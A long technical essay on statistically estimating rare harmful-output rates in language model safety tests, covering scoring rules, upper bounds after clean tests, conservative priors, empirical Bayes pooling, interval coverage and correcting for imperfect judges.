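A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Given the test and the prior, the probability that the next fresh trial will be harmful is the posterior mean, so a proper score for that probability must have its lowest expected penalty at the posterior mean. Itakura-Saito loss is proper. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that squared error in logarithms is not, but they also report it and find qualitatively identical results.

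Two loss functions can have the same best report but rank other reports differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) makes this point about forecasts in general. Suppose the posterior mean is 0.1% and two evaluators report 0.05% and 0.2%. Expected squared error is lower for 0.05%, which is closer to the mean. Expected Itakura-Saito loss is lower for 0.2%, whose excess over the minimum is 0.19, compared with 0.31 for 0.05%. A loss can therefore penalise underestimates more heavily while the posterior mean remains the best report.

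Itakura-Saito loss also changes the ranking of the estimates in the running example. Always reporting zero, which had the lowest mean squared error, has infinite loss because the formula divides by the estimate. The raw rate's average loss is also infinite, since the raw rate is often zero. The average loss is 0.13 for the informed prior, 0.31 for the Jeffreys estimate and 0.65 for the Laplace estimate. Even the default priors now do better than the raw rate, because they never report zero.

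An infinite penalty for reporting zero is arguably excessive, because it is the same whether the report follows 300 trials or 300 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a proper alternative that keeps the penalty finite, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss.

### Losses that justify a raised figure

Quantile loss applies one fixed penalty to each point of underestimation and another to each point of overestimation. If the penalty for underestimation is 19 times as large, the best estimate to report is the 95th percentile of the probability distribution for the true rate, because 19/(19 + 1) is 95%. If it is 4 times as large, the best estimate is the 80th percentile, which is 0.16% after a test with no harmful outputs. If the penalties are equal, the loss is proportional to absolute error and the best estimate is the median.

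Linex loss, which Hal Varian introduced in 1975, is roughly linear for errors in one direction and roughly exponential in the other. To penalize underestimates more heavily, the loss can be written as exp(cd) − cd − 1, where d = p − x is the amount by which the report is too low and c sets the steepness. Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, describes how to estimate an unknown parameter by minimizing the average of such a loss over the posterior. With c = 400, an estimate one percentage point too low incurs about 16 times the loss of an estimate one point too high, and the best report after no harmful outputs is twice the posterior mean.

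Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, defended deliberate bias using linex loss, which penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other. Economists had treated biased forecasts as evidence that forecasters were irrational. He showed that under such a loss, a rational forecaster shifts the forecast in the direction where errors are penalized less. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the best shift is half the loss function's steepness parameter times the variance. In his regression example, the shifted forecast has a lower expected loss than the unbiased one whatever the true values are.

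The size of the shift depends on the uncertainty, so no fixed margin is right for every test. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) has this as a central theme. In the table, the 95th percentile is 3.8 times the posterior mean after no harmful outputs, but only 1.8 times after five. A rule to double every estimate would therefore be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others.

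Linex loss can also be unstable for rare harms. If c rises from 400 to 1,000, the best report after 300 trials with no harmful outputs jumps from 0.20% to about 15%. The exponential penalty now grows faster than the posterior probability falls, so harm rates around 50% dominate the average, even though their posterior probability is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰, a level at which no prior is reliable. Quantile loss is much less sensitive to such extremes, since moving a tiny amount of probability from a harm rate of 5% to one of 50% doesn't change the 95th percentile.

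### Mean-unbiased and median-unbiased estimates

So far in this section, "unbiased" has meant mean-unbiased. Someone who worries about how often a test understates a danger may care more about median-unbiasedness, which the raw rate lacks. An estimate is median-unbiased if it is as likely to fall above the true rate as below it.

No other formula based on k alone can fix this for very low rates. In 300 trials, a model with a true rate below 0.23% produces no harmful outputs more than half the time. The median estimate is therefore the number the formula assigns to k = 0, which is the same for all these rates and so cannot equal each of them. Adding a random draw to the formula can restore the property, but then two evaluators with identical results would report different rates.

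A median-unbiased estimate also differs from a posterior median, because the first describes repeated tests of one model and the second describes the possible true rates given one test. After a test with no harmful outputs, the posterior median is 0.046%, less than half the posterior mean, because most categories with that result are very safe and the few that are not raise the mean.

Medians have the practical advantage that they still hold after a change of scale. If half the categories have harm rates below 0.046%, then half have less than a 37% chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 uses. Means do not carry over in this way, so an unbiased estimate of the harm rate can give a badly biased estimate of deployment risk. In the running example, putting the raw rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^1000 gives zero when the test finds no harmful outputs and at least 96% when it finds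 any. These estimates average 25%, while the true chance is 63%.

No estimate of this risk from 300 trials can be unbiased, because the average of any formula based on k is a polynomial in p of degree 300 or less, and the risk is a polynomial of degree 1,000. A calibrated estimate does exist, but the evaluator has to average the risk itself over the posterior, which gives 42% after no harmful outputs. Putting the posterior mean of 0.1% into the risk formula would give 63%, which is too high because the risk levels off as the harm rate rises.

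### Whether to build caution into the estimate

The case for deliberately raising an estimate is that underestimating a serious harm is usually worse than overestimating it, and that people act on the number they are given. Parulekar and Liu argue that evaluators should choose an estimator according to how bad each kind of error would be, and that one that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. By Zellner's argument, this choice is not irrational. If a company's rule automatically compares one reported number with a limit, raising that number may be the only way to build in caution.

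The main objection is that readers cannot undo the adjustment unless they know how large it was. In Zellner's own example, economic forecasters had mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated growth. He concedes that the errors alone do not show whether this was deliberate caution, irrationality or a peculiarity of the period. If a developer published a rate of 0.38% without explanation, readers would likewise be unable to tell whether the developer had deliberately adjusted it.

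Gneiting recommends announcing either the loss function or the target, such as the mean or a particular percentile, before anyone makes or scores a forecast. He simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the true process always forecast the correct mean, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 versus 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the statistician was reporting the mean. Under Gneiting's recommendation, a raised estimate is acceptable if it has a label such as "95th percentile". Ideally, he would have forecasters report a whole probability distribution.

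Raised figures are also hard to combine. Suppose twenty independent categories each produce no harmful outputs in 300 trials. One further trial in each would produce 0.020 harmful outputs on average, the sum of the twenty posterior means. The 95th percentiles add up to 0.077, but the 95th percentile of the sum of the rates is only about 0.031, because the twenty rates are unlikely all to be near the top of their ranges. Adding cautious estimates therefore gives a total far more cautious than intended. A team that used this total to plan for reports of harmful outputs would expect nearly four times as many as the posterior means imply.

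Evaluators can often account for unequal error costs in the decision rather than in the estimate. Suppose the harm from releasing a model is proportional to its harm rate, and the benefits outweigh the harm if the rate is below 0.2%. The expected net benefit then depends only on the posterior mean, so a model with a mean of 0.1% passes. Someone who thinks each harmful output does ten times as much harm should lower the limit to 0.02%, and the model fails. The two people can use the same estimate even though they disagree about the harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly computes a likelihood ratio from the test and compares it with an evidentiary threshold that is set separately. For example, one harmful output in 520 trials is 1.54 times as probable at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

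This works less well when the damage is not proportional to the harm rate. If one harmful output would be a catastrophe and further ones would add little, the decision depends on the chance of at least one, which can't be calculated from the posterior mean of p alone. It is better to estimate that chance directly, as in the 42% above, than to raise the estimate of p by some margin.

Separate reporting also has a weakness, because readers have no basis for choosing a margin if the estimate comes without its uncertainty. With the informed prior, the posterior mean is 0.10% both for no harmful outputs in 300 trials and for 300 harmful outputs in 300,000 trials, but the 95th percentile is 0.38% for the smaller sample and 0.11% for the larger. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting a posterior mean and a credible interval, a range that contains the true value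 with a stated posterior probability. Its method was designed for models' success rates on reasoning problems, but applies equally to harm rates.

The argument for separate reporting seems stronger, as long as evaluators report the uncertainty with the estimate. In the running example, an evaluator who finds no harmful outputs could report a mean of 0.10% and a 95th percentile of 0.38%, and state the prior used for both. The prior matters a lot because a test with no harmful outputs does little to correct it.

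## Calculation: what zero harmful outputs in a test can support

Tests for severe harms usually find no harmful outputs. In the running example, about three quarters of evaluators would find none in 300 trials, and 97% would find none if the harm were ten times rarer. The raw rate is then zero, but hardly anyone believes the true rate is zero, so the evaluator needs a better estimate or at least an upper limit.

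### The rule of three

If the true harm rate is p, a test of n trials comes back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. High rates make a clean test unlikely. We can therefore ask how high the rate would have to be for a clean test to have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend using it for samples above 30, and address the advice to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

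The bound means that if the true rate were 0.99% or more, at most one test in twenty would produce no harmful outputs. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.99%; that claim would require a prior. Laplace's uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, with n + 1 in place of n. Under the informed prior from earlier models, the probability that the rate is below 0.99% was already about 95% before the test, and a test with no harmful outputs raises it to 99.8%.

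Some evaluators use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends and so raises the upper end to 1.2%. The lower end is always zero when a test finds no harmful outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of the exact interval, since getting a positive lower bound on the rate of a rare harm takes a very large number of samples.

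### Five reports from one clean test

A developer about to serve a million requests might turn each candidate report into an expected number of harmful outputs.

| Report after 0 in 300 | Rate | Harmful outputs in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0% | 0 |
| Informed prior | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.17% | 1,700 |
| Laplace | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.99% | 9,900 |

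Every row uses the same data. The first four rows differ only in their priors, and the last row gives a limit rather than an estimate. The true number of harmful outputs for the model in the running example would be about 1,000. The estimate from the informed prior matches that exactly, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

With no harmful outputs in the data, the shrunken estimate is a/(n + m), where n is the number of real trials, m is the number of imaginary trials the prior adds, and a is the number of harmful outputs in those imaginary trials. More clean trials lower the estimate but don't reduce the relative difference between priors with different values of a. Laplace's prior has a = 1 and Jeffreys's has a = 0.5, so Laplace's estimate is about twice Jeffreys's after 300 clean trials or three million. Real harmful outputs quickly reduce this difference. After 30 of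 them in 300 trials, the two estimates differ by only about 1%.

The formula also has the awkward effect of making a model look safer after a clean test when the evaluator has less confidence in the prior mean. Suppose the prior mean stays at 0.25%, but the evaluator counts it as 20 trials instead of 200. The estimate after a clean test falls from 0.10% to 0.016%. At a strength of two trials, it falls to 0.0017%. This happens because a weak beta prior with a low mean puts most of its probability very close to zero and balances this with a small chance of very high rates, which a clean test then rules out.

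This happens in a well-known medical example from *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002). A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused 15 in every 10,000. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. The paper instead uses a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. This is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the trial, the estimated risk is 0.022%, nearly seven times lower than before. Yet an agent as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. The paper's general case for informative priors is convincing, but with this prior the estimate changes a lot on the evidence of 167 patients.

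They are also right that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the test's false positive rate with the rule of three gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the mean under an informed prior gave 5.3%. The rule of three gave a higher false positive rate, which made a real illness look less likely.

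Bounds also cause problems in comparisons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may mix methods and reach incoherent assessments. For example, suppose two models are tested in 300 trials each, and one produces no harmful outputs while the other produces one. If an evaluator reports the upper bound for the first and the raw rate for the second, the first gets 0.99% and the second gets 0.33%, so the model with fewer harmful outputs appears worse.

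### Clean trials for a one-in-a-million harm

A test needs 2,995,731 trials with no harmful outputs to bring the 95% upper bound on their rate down to one in a million. A result of 0 in 300 is very weak evidence that the rate is that low, because it would occur 97% of the time if the true rate were one in 10,000 and 99.97% of the time if it were one in a million.

Three million trials would not be enough to pass most models whose true rates are acceptable. A model with a true rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs in them. To have a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about one in 28 million. For a 90% chance of demonstrating any bound this way, a developer needs a model whose true rate is about 28 times lower than the bound.

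Kaur derives a more general limit by asking how far a clean test should move someone who is deciding between two possible rates, an unacceptable rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than one. A clean test multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

If the unacceptable rate p is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, finding no harmful outputs in 300 trials multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.86. Someone who began with even odds would still give the unacceptable rate a 46% probability. One harmful output in the 300 trials would have been stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.72. When p is above about 0.23%, and the acceptable rate is still half of p, finding none in 300 trials is stronger evidence than finding one, because finding none is then less likely.

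If a clean test counts as informative only when it multiplies the odds by τ or less, and evaluators can run at most N independent trials, then a clean test can be informative only for harm rates above roughly −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. With N = 100,000, r = 1/2 and τ = 1/2 (the test need only halve the odds), this limit is 1.4 in 100,000. For lower rates, no passive benchmark (a fixed list of prompts) of that size can provide the required evidence. Kaur asserts that current evidence does not exclude catastrophic harms that rare, but not that any particular kind is that rare.

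The limit depends on r less than one might expect. Comparing p with zero instead of half of p only halves the limit. If the comparison is with zero and τ is 0.05, the limit is 3/N, which is again the rule of three. Kaur concedes that the mathematics is elementary and claims only that the consequences for test design are new.

Kaur then compares eight public test suites with these requirements. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful outputs below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. At 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, but the largest suite has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time on the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 73% of the time on the 313 of StrongREJECT. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models, a suite would need about 3,700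 prompts per model, and none of the eight has that many.

Kaur assumes the harm rates, so these results are about the sizes of the suites. Two of the suites do not count harmful outputs, because XSTest uses safe prompts to find needless refusals and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Real suites are also likely to do worse than the calculation suggests, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. If 300 prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 158 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises from 0.99% to roughly 1.9%.

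Red-teaming can provide evidence without a larger list of prompts. Kaur's formula also covers red-teamers who adapt their attacks, provided that a whole campaign counts as one trial. If a team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than that single one. These percentages are illustrative, and to measure how often a team breaks dangerous models, a developer has to try the team on a model already known to be dangerous. Sampling methods that make rare outputs more common can also reduce the number of trials needed.

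### Software that never failed in testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Safety-critical software often reaches its final test with no known faults, and if it fails that test, engineers fix the fault and test again. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine results from random testing with prior assumptions about the failure probability and information about the inputs. The inputs need not be equally likely.

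Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a reactor shutdown system that had to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. For 99% confidence, it had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, or 4,602 under a uniform prior. They then consider what to do if the system fails on demand 1,000 and the engineers repair it. Restarting the same test ignores the earlier failure, and a system tested often enough will eventually pass by luck. If the evaluator keeps the failure in the record and does not assume the repair helped, the system must handle another 5,635 demands without a failure. The same objection to restarting applies when a developer patches a model after one harmful output and then reruns the same 300 prompts.

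They also call it "dangerously misleading" to treat a system that has passed as if its failure rate were equal to the bound. There is still a 1% chance that the rate is higher, and the bound gives no information about how much higher. Users want to know the chance of a long run without failure, and a clean test provides little assurance of that. With the uniform prior, there is only a 50% chance after 300 clean trials that the next 301 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for hours of operation. They conclude that an observer can reach very high confidence from a feasible test only by starting with very strong beliefs, and that those beliefs need a scientific foundation.

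### Worst-case priors and ranges of priors

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior, and the method fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible. In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) present in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the assessor states only the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. The worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single intermediate failure rate, because a test with no failures would have ruled out a very high rate, whereas a very low rate would cause few failures.

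Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability, before testing, that the harm rate is exactly zero, and then sees 300 clean trials. The worst case puts the other 50% on a rate of 0.43%, which would produce 300 clean trials 28% of the time, and the estimated harm rate is then 0.09%. If the assessor's initial probability is 10%, the worst-case estimate is 0.37%, and if it is 90%, the estimate is 0.013%. If the assessor gives no probability to a zero rate, the worst-case estimate can be arbitrarily close to 100% however long the clean test, so limiting it requires some belief from outside the data.

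For ordinary software, a formal proof or a good record with similar products might support such a belief. A harm rate of exactly zero is much less plausible for a language model that samples its text at random. Strigini and Povyakalo let the assessor replace zero with a very small rate, which helps, but it is not obvious what evidence would justify even a 50% probability that the rate is that low.

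*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who give probabilities for several ranges of failure rates. In one comparison, a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to support a claim about future operation. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, and assumes the worst within each range, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000. Most of the original claim's apparent strength therefore came from the exact shape of the prior, which few assessors could defend. An assessor also has to work out the worst case separately for each question, because a prior that is pessimistic about the next 46 demands may be optimistic about something else.

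Another response is to use a whole set of priors and report the range of estimates they give. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HIP-LLM. Its example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses, with each parameter of a beta prior allowed to vary from 1 to 3. The estimated chance of heads then runs from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is narrower than its priors imply.) The full method shares information between related kinds of task and weights each kind by how often users request it. An assessor can enter a vague belief, such as a reliability between 80% and 90%, given the weight of 30 to 100 observations.

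The HIP-LLM experiments covered four models answering coding and reading questions, with success rates between 42% and 91%, so failures were plentiful. A safety test with no harmful outputs gives a much wider range relative to the estimate. If the prior mean may be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5% and its strength from 50 to 400 trials, the estimate after 0 harmful outputs in 300 trials ranges from 0.014% to 0.29%, a factor of 20. After 30,000 trials with no harmful outputs, both ends are far lower, but the factor grows to nearly 40. The range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, but it may be too wide to settle a release decision.

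### Whether a prior lets a developer assume safety

The obvious objection is that a developer can choose a prior that gives the desired answer, and even a prior that looks innocuous can do this. For example, a prior that has a mean of 0.03% and carries the weight of a single trial gives an estimate of one in a million after 300 trials with no harmful outputs.

The usual reply is that reporting zero also makes an assumption. The raw rate is what the formula gives when a = 0, meaning no imaginary harmful outputs are added, and that is the most favourable value a developer could pick. Using it as a forecast means predicting no harmful outputs in even a billion requests on the basis of 300. The upper bound avoids a prior, but whoever decides on release must still weigh it against other evidence. The prior then returns through Kaur's threshold τ, which equals 1/(L × O), where L is the loss from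 releasing a dangerous model relative to the loss from a needless delay, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. With L = 100 and even odds, a clean test needs 9,204 trials to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from half that. If the odds start at one to ten, it needs about half as many.

This reply shows that an estimate of zero is not neutral, but it does not make developers' priors trustworthy. Expert opinion is a weak safeguard. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do, and that experts on critical software rarely see enough failures to learn from. It would help if developers fixed the prior before the test, based it on counts from earlier models, and published both a and m. Anyone who disagreed could then recalculate the estimate with their own values. The choice of a deserves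 the most scrutiny, because after a test with no harmful outputs the estimate is directly proportional to it.

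## Simulation studies: pooled categories and imperfect judges

A developer who tests several categories of harm can use the counts themselves to estimate how widely harm rates vary. If most categories produce few harmful outputs, a high count in one category is more likely to be partly luck. Empirical Bayes methods estimate a prior from all the counts and shrink each category's estimated rate toward the prior's mean. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between estimating every category separately and giving them all one common rate.

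### Ten categories with 30 trials each

Suppose an evaluator divides 300 trials equally among ten categories. Nine have a true harm rate of 1%, and the tenth has a rate of 10%. These rates are higher than the running example's 0.1%, at which nearly all the counts would be zero. In a typical test, six of the 1% categories produce no harmful outputs, three produce one each, and the tenth category produces three.

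The evaluator first finds the group mean, which is 6 harmful outputs in 300 trials, or 2%. The next step is to ask how much the true rates differ. If every category had a rate of 2%, the counts would have a variance of 30 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.588. The ten actual counts have a variance of 0.933, which is 1.587 times as large. If the true rates come from a beta distribution with strength m, the variance should exceed the binomial value by a factor of

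1 + (n − 1)/(m + 1)

With n = 30, a factor of 1.587 gives m = 48. Each category's estimate is then (k + 0.96)/(30 + 48), where 0.96 is 2% of 48. Categories with no harmful outputs get 1.2%, those with one get 2.5%, and the tenth category's estimate falls from a raw rate of 10% to 5.1%.

The raw rate's weight in this average is n/(n + m), which is 38% for 30 trials and 86% for 300, so the estimate for a category with fewer trials depends less on its raw rate. This can change the order of the categories. A category with 18 harmful outputs in 300 trials has a raw rate of 6% and a pooled estimate of 5.4%, which puts it above the tenth category. Hospital statisticians face the same difficulty with small hospitals.

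To measure the benefit of pooling, we keep this prior (mean 2%, strength 48 trials) and average the errors over repeated tests of the same ten categories. The errors below are in squared percentage points.

| Estimate | Error in the nine ordinary categories, added up | Error in the tenth | Total | Average estimate for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 29.7 | 30.0 | 59.7 | 10% |
| One common rate | 12.7 | 66.2 | 78.9 | 1.9% |
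| Partial pooling | 7.8 | 28.7 | 36.5 | 5.1% |

Partial pooling cuts the total error by 39%, almost entirely in the nine ordinary categories. The tenth category's squared error hardly changes, but its estimate is now about half the true rate on average, which a team looking only at the total error would miss.

The comparison also makes pooling look better than it would in practice, because it keeps the prior fixed. An evaluator would refit the prior to each new set of counts, and ten small counts provide little data for that. The next table keeps the counts for the nine ordinary categories the same and changes only the tenth.

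| Harmful outputs in the tenth category | How often | Raw rate | Fitted prior strength | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 3.3% | unlimited | 1.3% |
| 2 | 23% | 6.7% | 1,710 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 24% | 10.0% | 48 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 18% | 13.3% | 21 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 16.7% | 13 | 12.5% |

When the tenth category, the dangerous one, produces two harmful outputs, the counts vary barely more than chance would predict, so the fit treats the ten categories as nearly identical and estimates the tenth's rate at 1.8%. The tenth category produces two or fewer in 41% of tests. Averaged over all its possible counts, the pooled estimate has a mean squared error of 41, compared with 30 for the raw rate. Pooling therefore makes the estimate worse for the category that matters most, although the estimates for the other nine still improve a lot.

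When harms are very rare, the tests may find no harmful outputs to fit the method to. If all ten categories had a true rate of 0.1%, all ten counts would be zero in 74% of tests, and the method above would estimate a rate of zero for every category. A fully Bayesian version avoids this by also putting priors on the group's mean and spread. But with ten zeros, those priors largely determine the answer, much as the choice of prior does for a single test with no harmful outputs.

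Pooling makes most sense when the evaluator has no reason, before the test, to expect any particular category to be worse. This may be true of twenty similar kinds of fraud request. But if the developer has just trained the model on a large amount of virology, the evaluator has reason to expect the biology category to be worse, and can leave it out of the pool or add a term to the statistical model for the known difference.

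### Multilevel models in AI evaluation

*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, presents software for this kind of analysis that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2025. The software fits multilevel generalized linear models, in which the log-odds of success can be a sum of effects, such as those of the AI model, the task and the domain. Effects of the same type share a group distribution. The log-odds scale suits rare events better than plain percentages do, because on it 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%.

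The framework is meant to estimate capabilities in question-answering and agentic tests, including tests with fewer than 20 data points. Estimating rare harms is a different problem because a category with a harm rate of 0.1% gives no harmful outputs in 20 trials 98% of the time, so its estimate would come almost entirely from the group and the priors.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses HiBayES to test whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions. For each combination of settings, it compares a full run of 2,000 trials with the part of that run before a stopping rule would have ended it. A hierarchical model then pools the differences into one overall effect, which seems a good use of pooling because the check is mainly about that effect. The paper also uses the model to settle individual comparisons that their own data left undecided. This is riskier, because data from the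 other comparisons may then determine the result.

### Separate priors for each prompt

By contrast, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, did not pool. They sent 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sampled up to 50 answers to each, and gave each request its own Jeffreys prior. When the model always picked the most likely next piece of text, it refused 98 of the 100. With random sampling, the most probable number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one request had a very low refusal probability.

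The difference between 98 and 94 is partly real, since random sampling reveals failures that a single fixed answer misses, and partly due to the prior. Even if a model refused all 100 requests all 50 times, the expected number of requests above the 95% line under this method would be only about 98. With ten answers per request, all refusals, it would be about 70. Longjohn and colleagues note that the method is conservative when there are few answers.

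Separate priors distort an average more. Each Jeffreys prior adds half a harmful output, so 100 of them add 50. A model that produced no harmful outputs in 5,000 answers would get an estimated average harm rate of 0.98%, nearly ten times the rate in the running example. A prior fitted to all 100 requests would largely avoid this, and with 50 answers per request, the requests that the model rarely refuses would still stand out. Pooling is more attractive here than in the ten-category example because there are more groups and more data in each.

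They also tried choosing each new request by how much its answer was expected to reduce the uncertainty. Over 1,000 simulated runs, this worked faster than taking requests in turn for comparing two models' answers. It gave no significant advantage for refusals, where most requests behaved alike. None of these simulations tested truly rare rates. The threshold was a 5% failure rate, and 50 answers to one request cannot distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from zero.

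### Rankings of simulated models

Hariri and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on language models simulated as biased coins. Eleven simulated models, with average success rates from 23% to 73%, answered 30 questions up to 80 times each. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, ranking the models by the posterior mean under a uniform prior reached the correct order faster than ranking them by Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

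This is not evidence that shrinking beats the raw rate. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior and the same number of trials for every model, the posterior mean ranks the models exactly as the raw rate does. A ranking test cannot detect the main fault of default priors when harm is rare, which is that they move every estimate toward 50%.

Their second simulation is more relevant to informed priors. They took eight simulated models, changed each one slightly to imitate an update, and used 1 to 16 trials per question from the old version as a prior for the new one. The update altered the true ranking in about 86% of cases. Across 50,000 repetitions, the old results improved the ranking when there were few new trials, but the stronger priors made it worse when there were more. Successes were again far from rare, but the theory for a single harm rate also implies that a prior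 with too much weight can make estimates worse.

### Coverage of intervals at small sample sizes

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) measured coverage by simulation to choose the default methods for the software package evalstats. For pass/fail data, he simulated twelve pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions of each condition.

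| 95% interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| t interval | 72.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 16.6% |

The t interval is the raw pass rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results and uses the spread of their averages. If all 15 items pass, the estimated standard error is zero and every new sample is identical, so both intervals shrink to a single point at 100% and miss the true pass rate. At a true failure rate of 2%, this happens in 74% of 15-item tests.

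The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate rather than the observed rate. For k harmful outputs in n trials, its center is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which shrinks the observed rate toward one half. After no harmful outputs in 300 trials, the center is 0.63%. So the same adjustment can produce a reliable interval but a poor single estimate.

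A failure rate of 2% is twenty times the 0.1% in the running example. For 300 trials at 0.1%, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals have 96.3% coverage by exact calculation. The bootstrap and t intervals have only 26%, because they miss the true rate whenever a test records no failures. The ranking in the table therefore holds for this rarer harm, by a wider margin.

The better intervals, Wilson and Jeffreys, have low coverage at some very low rates. After one harmful output in 300 trials, the Wilson interval starts at 0.059%. If the true rate is just below that, any harmful output makes the interval miss, and coverage drops to 84%. Jeffreys coverage drops to about 90% at a true rate just below 0.036%. In these cases the interval lies above the true rate and makes a very safe model look too dangerous, which is usually the less serious mistake.

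### Correcting for a judge's errors

All the calculations so far assume that the labels are right. For an imperfect judge, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives the average share of flagged outputs, q, from the true harm rate p and the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

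p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The evaluator substitutes the observed share of flags for q. If TPR and FPR are known exactly, the result is unbiased because it is a linear function of an unbiased estimate. If the evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR from human labels, the result is only approximately unbiased.

If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 8 of 1,000 outputs, the corrected harm rate is (0.8% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or −0.22%. The estimate is negative because the judge would be expected to flag about 10 outputs even if none were harmful. When the true harm rate is 0.1%, about 35% of such tests give a negative estimate. Without these to balance the estimates that are too high, the formula would be biased upward.

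Truncation, which replaces negative estimates with zero, reduces the mean squared error in this example from 0.136 to about 0.08 squared percentage points. But the truncated estimates average 0.20%, twice the true rate, and the excess accumulates when someone adds up estimates for many categories. Truncation also reintroduces estimates of zero, which nobody should take literally. A prior on the harm rate avoids both negative and zero estimates. With the informed prior used for the clean test (a mean of 0.25% and a strength of 200 trials), 8 flags in 1,000 give a posterior mean of about 0.10%.

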